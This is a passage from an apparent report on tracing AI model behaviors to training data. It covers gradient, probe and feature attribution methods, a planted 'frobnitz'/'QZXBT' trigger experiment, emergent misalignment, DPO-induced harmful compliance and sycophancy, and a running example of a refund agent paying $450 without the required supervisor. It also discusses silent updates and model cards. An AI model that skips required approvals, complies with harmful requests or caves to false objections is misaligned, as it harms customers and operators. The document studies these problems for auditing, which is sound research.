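TRAK shortens the gradients before comparing them. It multiplies each one by the same table of random numbers, P, which produces a much shorter list, φ = P g. Random mixing of this kind roughly preserves the angles between lists. The error is about 1/√d, where d is the length of the short list, so it is around 0.09 for 128 numbers and 0.004 for 65,536. The score is then

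TRAK(z, q) = φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ_z.

Each row of the table Φ is one training example's shortened gradient, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The expression in parentheses replaces the Hessian.

Multiplying by its inverse whitens the gradients, which shrinks the directions that are strong across the whole training set. Nearly all of the shop's conversations push the agent toward polite customer-service phrasing, so similar phrasing adds little to the score between two conversations. Similarity in a rarer direction, such as paying without a supervisor, adds more. The full method also averages over several projections or checkpoints, although simplified versions often skip this.

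### How gradient size can pass for relevance

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the query gradient is (1, 0), so only the first weight matters for the $450 payment. Two training conversations, A and B, have the gradients in this table. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, and the query gradient has length 1.

| Conversation | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Length | Cosine |
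|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
| B | (0.6, 8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 8 = 0.6 | 8.02 | 0.6 / 8.02 ≈ 0.07 |

The dot product ranks B first, while cosine similarity ranks A first. Almost all of B's gradient falls on the second weight, which is unrelated to the payment. B could be a long conversation full of unusual product names that the model predicts badly, which would give it a large gradient in many directions. In a model with billions of weights, a gradient that large has a large dot product with almost any query's gradient by chance, so the same few conversations can top the list for every behavior an auditor investigates.

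The dot product correctly predicts that one plain training step on B would raise the probability of the payment slightly more than one step on A would. But it is a poor guide for an investigation because it gives so little indication of whether B has anything to do with refunds. Correcting for curvature doesn't change the order in this example unless the Hessian links the two weights, because the query's gradient is zero for the second weight and rescaling it has no effect.

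Chang and colleagues saw the same problem at full scale when they searched the 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, looking for those behind its answers to factual questions. They scored each method by 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, averaged over the questions, so a perfect score is 1. The dot product scored 0.003, and the cosine, which divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, scored 0.252. Without that division, long irrelevant passages often ranked at the top.

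The paper's own method, TrackStar, scored 0.338. It divides each number in a gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients, shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers, whitens it, and takes the cosine between the passage's gradient and the query's. The whitening step also uses gradients from the queries, which reduces the credit a passage gets for resembling the wording of the questions.

The cosine has the opposite weakness. In the two-weight example, a conversation with the gradient (0.001, 0) scores 1.0 even though training on it hardly changes the model. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ranked passages for factual questions were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. They attribute this to the division by gradient length, which makes one mention of a name count heavily in a very short text.

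### What each method needs and how well it matches retraining

Two further methods follow the training run more closely. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. MAGIC works backward through every training step to calculate how the query's loss depends on the weight training gave to each example. This method captures the indirect effects TracIn misses, but the auditor has to repeat the run exactly, including the order of the data. To save disk space, MAGIC stores only some of the intermediate states and recomputes the rest. In one version in the Bergson library, the number of stored states grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100.

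The standard accuracy test retrains a model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, an attribution method predicts the strength of the behavior by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The method's accuracy is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured strengths, where 1 means the method puts the retrained models in the right order and 0 means it does no better than chance. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared the scores with 400 retrained models. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 random halves of the data, with five models for each half.

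| Method | What the auditor needs | Correlation (Quirke and colleagues) | Correlation (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product at one checkpoint | Data, final checkpoint | not tested | 0.06 |
| TracIn | Data, checkpoints saved during training | not tested | not tested |
| TRAK | Data, final checkpoint | not tested | not tested |
| TrackStar | Data, final checkpoint, the optimizer's running averages | 0.18 | 0.26 |
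| EK-FAC influence functions | Data, final checkpoint | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| SOURCE | Data, several checkpoints | 0.39 | not tested |
| MAGIC | Data in its original order, starting checkpoint, all settings | 0.98 | not tested |

The near-zero score for the plain dot product fits the two-weight example. The methods that use only the final checkpoint do better, but their correlations are between 0.18 and 0.39, so they should be used to choose which training data to test by retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also reports that several studies of language models found only a weak match between influence scores and the actual effect of removing or reweighting data.

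MAGIC's accuracy makes it attractive to a team that trained its own adapter and kept everything needed to repeat the run. MAGIC usually can't trace a behavior back to the base model's original training, because most suppliers of open models publish only the final checkpoint.

High scores for methods like MAGIC mostly concern a single training run. In *dattri-LLM*, which describes another library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on 512 short texts. For each of 50 texts, they then replayed the training with only that text missing. A method that follows the run's optimizer step by step reached a correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes, and MAGIC reached 0.833. In Li and colleagues' test of single removals, which averaged over 50 seeds, their own method reached 0.40. The methods differ, so the gap doesn't come only from the seeds, but the two tests also measure different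 things. The replay is the right comparison if the shop wants to know why the agent it deployed paid $450, but the shop needs the average over seeds to know whether retraining without certain conversations would fix the problem.

Quirke and colleagues checked one of these methods, MAGIC, by retraining a larger model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them about hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

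### The largest uses and their cost

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers were studying an AI assistant's answers, but the larger model behind that assistant was too expensive to use. According to Chang and colleagues, that work searched only a small sample of the training text. Their own study of an 8-billion-parameter model covered its entire original training set of 160 billion tokens, and the shortened gradients took up 87 terabytes.

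Li and colleagues searched 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Computing the gradients took 180 to 200 hours on two graphics processors, and storing them took 334 to 1,815 gigabytes, depending on the settings. Scoring 1,000 queries against all the examples then took 4 to 18 minutes. Dattri-LLM has run on a 110-billion-parameter model, but that was a speed test on 512 texts, not a search of a real training set.

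Li and colleagues tested the scores for the 70-billion-parameter model by taking one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measuring how much more likely the model's answer became. Nobody checked the scores by retraining the model, which takes much more compute. On GPT-2, the one-step test ranked the gradient methods in much the same order as retraining did. But it measures what an example would do to the finished model, whereas an auditor wants to know what the example did during training.

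Attribution is much easier for a team with a single adapter, because the team needs gradients only for the adapter's weights. If each conversation's gradient were compressed to 65,536 numbers, the gradients of 10,000 conversations would take up about 2.6 gigabytes.

### Searching the training data for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words that the model produced. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool searches trillions of tokens for passages that match a response word for word, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 450 tokens.

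*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) explains the steps of a similar tool, SimpleTrace:

1. Starting from each token in the response, the program finds the longest stretch of text that also occurs in the training data.
2. It estimates how rare each stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the rarest. A response of 450 tokens leaves 23 stretches.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch and shows the text around the match.

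The second step removes phrases like "thank you for your patience", which occur in many documents by chance. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping stretches of text, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the training data.

Exact matching fails when the details change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when the variables in a longer piece of code were renamed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first, because every new name breaks the match. Refund conversations have the same problem, since each has its own customer, order number and amount. Searching for the $450 payment call would probably find nothing, even if the archive held fifty conversations that taught the agent to make it.

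BM25, the standard formula for ranking search results by shared words, scores passages on the words they have in common with the query and gives more credit to rare ones. It beat every gradient method in Chang and colleagues' study at finding passages that state a fact, scoring 0.687 against 0.338 for TrackStar. But one training step on a passage BM25 had found raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.83 percentage points, compared with 2.11 for TrackStar's passages. The second comparison somewhat favors TrackStar, because a gradient product predicts the effect of one training step. Still, a passage can state a fact clearly and have little effect on the model.

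Sindlinger and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they retrained the model. They studied facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained a model on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported the facts it had learned. They removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, and many that contained only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some supporting sentences probably escaped the filter, and some right answers may be guesses based on what usually goes together. Even so, a search would have found matching sentences for facts that the model could get right without them.

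Training data can cause a preference without ever mentioning it, as in subliminal learning, so text matching can miss the data responsible. It is still a quick way to find conversations worth reading, and retraining without them can then show whether they mattered.

### Attribution within one run

Some research on agents uses the word "attribution" for a different question, which is what part of the agent's context led to an action. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, a study from Huawei, treat a run as a list of components c₁, c₂, …, such as user messages, tool results and stored memories. A method gives each component that came before the action a score for its contribution. One way to get the score is to delete the component and measure the change in the action's probability:

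score(cᵢ) = log p(action | full context) − log p(action | context without cᵢ).

This method is also leave-one-out, but it removes text from the prompt instead of examples from the training data. It needs one extra pass through the model per component and no retraining.

In the shop's case, the customer may have written that a manager had already approved the $450. If deleting that message makes the payment much less likely, the message triggered it. The next step, training-data attribution, would be to look for the conversations that taught the agent to accept such claims without checking.

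The right source also depends on what the auditor wants explained. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message explains where it got the reservation number. They built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions. Their best system, which combines three small open models with a language model that settles disagreements, found the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the strongest commercial model they tested. They note that these sources come from the visible record of the run, and that finding one is different from finding a cause inside the model.

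The difference is especially important for skills in the weights. Every question in that benchmark has a source somewhere in the run, but if the shop asks which policy allowed the $450 refund, the true source may be a document that was never in the agent's prompt. A method that ranks the messages will still put one of them at the top. The shop can check the result by removing messages one at a time. If the agent still pays without involving a supervisor no matter which message is removed, the cause is probably in the weights, and the shop should look for it in the training data.

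## How reliably can a behavior be traced to its training data?

The shop can rank its training conversations by their influence on the $450 refund, but it can't tell whether the top-ranked ones caused the habit, because it has no known answer to check the ranking against. A researcher can test attribution methods by planting a behavior through known training examples and checking whether the methods find them.

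Nautiyal ran this test for reinforcement learning in October 2026 and published it as BehaviorTrace, a set of programs that other researchers can use to check their own methods. The results were mostly negative. Experiments with supervised training have had better results, although some behaviors don't come from any small set of examples.

### A planted behavior with a known cause

Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Supervised training on ten examples first gave the model a hint of the association, and 1,000 steps of GRPO followed. In each step, the model wrote four attempts, or rollouts, for each of four prompts. During the first 200 steps, a program chose half of the rollouts at random and gave a large bonus to any of these that contained QZXBT. The rollouts that earned the bonus, about 9% of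 the total, are the known cause of the behavior.

To check that those rollouts caused the behavior, Nautiyal retrained the model without them, in an earlier version of the experiment where the bonus continued throughout training. The share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different seeds. The smallest drop was only three prompts, but removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share in any run. In the first run, the model retrained without those rollouts still produced QZXBT for about 65% of the prompts, because the ten starting examples had already taught it part of the habit.

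### Finding the steps but not the rollouts

Nautiyal then ranked the rollouts with several gradient methods, including cosine similarity to the behavior's gradient, TracIn and a simplified TRAK. Each method picked the same number of rollouts as had earned the bonus, so a perfect method would score 100%. A control ranked the rollouts by gradient size alone, regardless of the behavior. The table gives the percentage of correct picks in the three runs. TracIn and TRAK scored almost the same as cosine similarity.

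| Ranking | All 1,000 steps | Only the early steps in which the model was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behavior's gradient | 40.4, 38.3, 42.1 | 47.3, 45.1, 46.0 |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2, 39.6, 38.5 | 46.6, 46.5, 45.0 |
| Random picks | 8.7, 10.0, 8.1 | 47.5, 47.6, 44.3 |

Over the whole run, the gradient methods did 4 to 5 times better than chance. But the control, which had no information about QZXBT, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every gradient method in two of the three runs.

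GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the rollouts for a prompt. The bonus created such differences by going to only some rollouts, and the steps where it did so had large gradients. The methods identified when the model was learning, but not which rollouts taught it to write QZXBT. Among the early steps, they did no better than random picks.

Nautiyal had saved only one combined gradient per step, so all 16 rollouts in a step got the same score and no method could have separated them. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have been right only 55% to 58% of the time. If the shop logs its training this way, the most it can learn is when a habit formed.

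Another baseline, which considered only rollouts from late in training, found none of the planted ones because the bonus had ended by step 200. An auditor who starts from the most recent data could likewise miss an early cause.

### Individual rollouts and single words

To compare individual rollouts, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each rollout generated at step 100 to stand in for the hashed originals. The test checks whether a method ranks an answer with QZXBT above an answer to the same prompt without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

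At that stage the model rarely left out the planted word, so it gave a low probability to answers without the word. Ranking the answers by that probability separates those with the word from those without it fairly well. In the third run this baseline scored 0.724, against 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the better of two cosine methods. An attribution method that seems to find the behavior may only be finding text to which the model gives a high probability.

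After Nautiyal corrected for this, the results changed from run to run.

| Ranking, after the correction | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behavior's gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Nautiyal had defined success in advance as the cosine clearly beating both guessing and gradient size. None of the three runs met that standard. When Nautiyal generated new rollouts from the second run's checkpoint, its cosine score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from guessing. A margin of error calculated from one batch of rollouts doesn't include this variation, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. The behavior also varied, as the three finished models answered 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts with QZXBT despite identical settings.

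One signal held in all three runs. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted word alone, rather than of the whole answer, with the gradient of the same word in other answers the model had written. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. They were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 when the comparison used a constructed answer with the word placed at the start. An auditor investigating the $450 refund should therefore start from the payment call in the real conversation rather than a made-up example.

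In a long answer, the few tokens that express a behavior contribute little to the total gradient, which may be why the signal disappears when a method scores whole rollouts. Nautiyal presents the single-word result as a lead for future work, since it concerns one planted token. A habit that affects a whole answer, such as flattery, may have no single word to examine.

Nautiyal caught two mistakes that would be easy for anyone to make. An early version of the software saved only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient. Those numbers covered about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary, and QZXBT wasn't among them, so every score from that version was meaningless. Later, a training run silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the checkpoints and bonus records of the two. The run passed a simple check that the model had trained, but Nautiyal caught the problem by checking that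 each run started fresh and had the expected number of rollouts. A shop could check the same things in its provenance log.

The experiment covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word, which a text search would have found almost perfectly. The methods might do better with algorithms that, unlike GRPO, don't rescale rewards within each group. But even in this fairly easy case, with a concentrated cause and an exactly defined behavior, they didn't reliably find the rollouts responsible.

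Gradient scores can still be useful during reinforcement learning. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each rollout during training by comparing its gradient with the gradient of solutions that people preferred. They discard rollouts with negative scores and give more weight to those with high ones. On grade-school math problems, one model reached an exact-match score of 68.4%, compared with 62.0% under ordinary training. This is evidence that the scores pick out helpful training data, but it doesn't show that they could be used to trace a particular habit to the rollouts that produced it.

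### Bad advice and influence scores

Retraining experiments support gradient methods more clearly for supervised fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. The model developed emergent misalignment, and about 45% of its answers to 44 broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, were misaligned. The researchers scored how much each training example influenced these answers, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and data orders.

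Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The influence scores therefore reflected real differences in effect, including in the middle of the ranking, since models trained on successive tenths of the data generally became more misaligned as the scores rose.

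However, the model was still misaligned 40% of the time after Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential examples. All of the examples were bad advice, and training on even the least influential fifth alone produced a misaligned model. Attribution could rank the examples by how much harm they did, but no small group of them accounted for the misalignment.

The ranking also depends on which model produces the scores. On the career and education datasets, scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from the same model trained with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering with another model's scores generally worked less well than using the model's own. A team that used a cheaper model's ranking could remove conversations that were suppressing the behavior and make its agent worse.

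Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made some examples more influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by those qualities had a smaller effect than choosing them by influence.

### Probes and preference data

A probe is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to some property of its text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, uses probes instead of gradients to trace a behavior that nobody deliberately trained into the model back to its training data.

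After direct preference optimization (DPO), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

The method has three steps:

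1. For prompts where the model now complies and previously refused, subtract the activations for the old answer from those for the new one. The average difference is the probe.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
3. Rank the training pairs by the cosine between their difference and the probe.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was crude or harmful, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language-model judge achieved, though those two methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs cut the behavior by 78%, with a small loss on math problems. These results are causal evidence because the model was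 retrained each time.

Twenty language models had written the answers, and the simplest change, removing everything from the four worst, was also the most effective, cutting the behavior by 84%. OLMo's developers release their intermediate checkpoints and training data, so the researchers could compare the model before and after DPO and identify which models had supplied the bad pairs. Once they had the probe, scoring the whole dataset with it cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

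### A cause spread over the whole dataset

The same probe method failed on a different habit in a related model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a factual question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. The test used 1,000 questions and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to claims that research proves the answer wrong. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

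A person reading the 260,000 training pairs wouldn't find the cause. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. According to a judge model's ratings, accepted answers agreed with users slightly less often than rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the accepted one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that ranked highest with the probe didn't reduce the habit after retraining. Another selection method, applied to part of the data, didn't produce a subset clearly worse than random pairs either.

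The cause was how the developers had produced the data. For half of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the accepted answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the accepted ones, the rate was 0.6%.

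Reversing the labels also trains the model to prefer worse answers, so that comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of sycophancy. Stronger evidence comes from 15 models that Blank and colleagues trained with answers from different pairs of teachers. The ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers tend to be more sycophantic and may also differ from smaller ones in other ways, but the experiments do show that the choice of teachers caused the change.

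The researchers traced the habit to the dataset as a whole, but not to any individual examples. They estimate that a developer could delete more than 70% of the full dataset without reducing the habit. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the accepted answers produced less than half of the increase, so much of the signal was in the difference between the accepted and rejected answers. The researchers could not have found this explanation in an archive that kept only the accepted answers or didn't record which model wrote each answer.

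The shop might train its refund agent on pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. If the strong model were slightly more likely to believe a customer who says a manager has approved a refund, the agent could pick up that tendency in the same way.

### Attribution through features

Some researchers look inside the model for a link between the training data and the behavior. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers describe each feature by the texts that activate it, such as sarcastic writing or requests to ignore safety rules.

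Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields. Training on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and safety. The researchers tested whether a feature causes misbehavior by adding its direction to the activations of a well-behaved model. Adding one feature made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Turning down such features in misaligned models brought the rate close to 1% in some cases. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The size of a feature's change during training didn't predict how much misbehavior it could cause, so an auditor can't identify the features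 that cause misbehavior just by picking those that changed most.

That establishes a causal link from feature to behavior, but the link from training data to feature is only a correlation. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. But the developers of these models haven't published their training data, so the documents came from a substitute collection. Nobody knows whether the models trained on those documents, or whether removing them would have prevented the features from forming.

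Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, even after the researchers tidied them into questions and answers. When Gemma was fine-tuned on new conversations that a language model wrote from the same documents, its misalignment rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for conversations based on random documents. The subject matter therefore had some effect, but so did the form of the text, and the experiment doesn't show whether the conversational format or the machine-written wording was responsible.

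In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a simple formula to link training data to behavior. They approximated a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's tendency to refuse requests as a weighted sum of 75 features. They took one training step on each of 200 examples and calculated how the weights in the formula would change. Some examples had side effects on unrelated topics. Training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" also pushed a feature about religious and ethnic groups toward refusal and one about copyright toward compliance.

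This method traces examples to the formula, which is only a rough stand-in for the model. The formula predicted whether the model would refuse with 64% to 70% accuracy, where always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 50% to 68%. Retraining without examples that a human reviewer judged to have the wrong effect raised accuracy by 4.5 points over training on all 200 examples, a gain of nine answers on a test of 200 prompts. Removing examples by an automatic rule gained only half a point. The evidence for cause is weak because Habibi and colleagues used one seed and no control with randomly removed examples, and they acknowledge that they can't yet credit the gain to their method.

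*Concept Influence* (2026) connects the feature methods with the gradient methods. It measures an example's influence on a concept inside the model instead of on one output, and it shows that simple probe methods approximate this measure, perform about as well and run more than ten times faster. In one of its experiments, a model trained on the safest 5% of a dataset, as ranked by a probe method, matched the ability of a model trained on all of it and scored much lower on a test for "evil" behavior. This is evidence that selecting data by these rankings can change a model's behavior, but the experiment tested a broad trait and removed 95% of the data.

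### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes the best-documented case from a commercial model, in which the company traced an odd habit through several versions of its models without using gradients or probes.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team investigating the model's verbal habits to include them in its investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

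The first clue came from records of ordinary use. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Responses written with Nerdy selected made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The second came from the training records. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped the team compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This was unintended. The reward favored a playful style, and some of the playful answers mentioned creatures.

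OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But over the course of training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. According to OpenAI, training spread the habit to other settings, and reusing the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning then strengthened it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

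OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the team found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the goblin mentions.

The evidence that the reward caused the behavior is strong, because comparing outputs from the same task rules out differences between tasks. But OpenAI's account doesn't include a leave-out test, in which a model is retrained without the reward. Mentions of goblins dropped after the company retired the Nerdy personality, but that change also removed instructions that had encouraged a playful style, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward alone.

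The investigation depended on records that let OpenAI link each response to the user's chosen personality, read the text of the training outputs, and see the scores from each reward separately. The team could have seen that training favored goblins from a total score per output, but it needed the separate scores to learn which reward was responsible. It also needed the text, because it couldn't have searched hashes of the outputs for goblins. It helped that a program could find the habit by searching for a word.

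### Which behaviors an auditor can trace

An auditor is most likely to trace a behavior to its source when the training was supervised and the cause lies in a small part of the data. If ten conversations taught the refund agent to skip the supervisor, gradient or probe scores may well rank them near the top, and retraining without them can confirm that they caused the behavior.

If removing the highest-ranked conversations doesn't help, the cause may still be in the data. It may be something many conversations share, such as the model that wrote them, the prompt that model was given or the supplier they came from. The shop can retrain with one of these replaced, as Blank and colleagues did with their teachers. This takes fewer training runs than testing thousands of conversations, but only a shop that labeled its data by source can do it.

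No method has reliably traced a behavior learned through reinforcement learning to individual rollouts, but tracing it to a reward is more realistic. The shop could collect all its training attempts at large refunds, separate those that involved a supervisor from those that didn't, and compare their scores on the same requests. If the attempts without a supervisor scored higher, perhaps because they finished in fewer steps, the reward is a likely cause, and the shop can check by retraining with a corrected one. A sycophantic tone would be harder to investigate this way, because somebody would first have to label the answers that have it.

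All of these approaches start from a behavior that somebody has already noticed. To find unknown behaviors, Goodfire tried comparing changes in the model's answers to ordinary user prompts with the differences within its training pairs, then grouping the ones that matched. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, so the method exposed a real problem that nobody had specified. Another group had the same kind of prompt, but its accepted training answers were refusals, meant to teach the opposite. The researchers don't claim that the groups alone would have led them to the formatting instructions that triggered the behavior. A shop using this method might learn that its agent had changed how it handles large refunds, but still have to work out which customers were getting them without a supervisor.

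## How can records be kept tied to the current model?

Once the shop has traced the $450 refund to a faulty reward or a batch of bad conversations, it will fix the cause, retrain the agent and deploy a new adapter. The agent's test results, model card and audit report will still describe the old adapter until someone updates them, which developers often fail to do.

### Model cards get shorter

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the site's labels to link each fine-tuned model to its parent. About 67% of the models had a model card. When both parent and child had a card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, roughly half the parent's length. About 30% of the derived models had cards with phrases like "automatically generated", which suggests that training software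 wrote at least part of them.

Length is a crude measure, because a short card may link to the parent model's. But training software can fill in only what it has access to, such as the learning rate and the dataset's name, and not what the developer wanted the model to learn or whether the model kept its earlier skills.

The records of popular models also have gaps. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had safety-related content, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs through generated data, distillation or feedback. This omission matters because Blank and colleagues found that the choice of teacher models alone can make a student sycophantic.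 Chae and colleagues propose a card that starts with this heritage instead of the model's abilities.

### Models that change behind a fixed name

Many companies don't hold their agent's weights. They send requests to a provider's model by name, and the provider can change the system behind that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects behavior without public disclosure. The change may be to the weights, a safety filter, the standing instructions or the rules for choosing which model handles a request.

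One study used only public documents and ordinary access to score nine companies that sell access to their own models. Its 29 questions covered versions, change notices and safety tests.

| What the provider does | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to request one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes a list showing which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
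| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one it tested | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a version dated August 7, 2025, but the report doesn't identify which version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic earned the partial credit because it names the version it tested, although some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest across several internal versions.

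The same model can also differ between the companies that host it, partly because hosts often round the weights to save memory. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, but the other six hosts in the study don't. Replicate, another host, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can return to the version tested. This is good evidence that providers could tie records to a specific version of a model.

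Outsiders could test the models themselves, but six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses broadly enough to discourage such tests. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often models changed. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

### Audit results that outlive the model

New York City requires an independent bias audit of software used in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit stays accurate that long. Models from five companies read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each test, while the founder's name and university varied. One run tested 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 requests. Facchini made 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and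 October 2026.

Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same dated name and through the same service. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, where a standard deviation measures how much the amounts typically vary. In 2025 it had also favored French names over White American names by 0.30 standard deviations, but that gap had disappeared by 2026.

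If nothing had changed, a difference this large in the overall pattern of nine effects would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. No single effect passed the strictest test, which allowed for the nine comparisons and the small number of founder names. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation. The evidence comes from only one model, and in 2025 Facchini's software didn't save the version name returned with each response.

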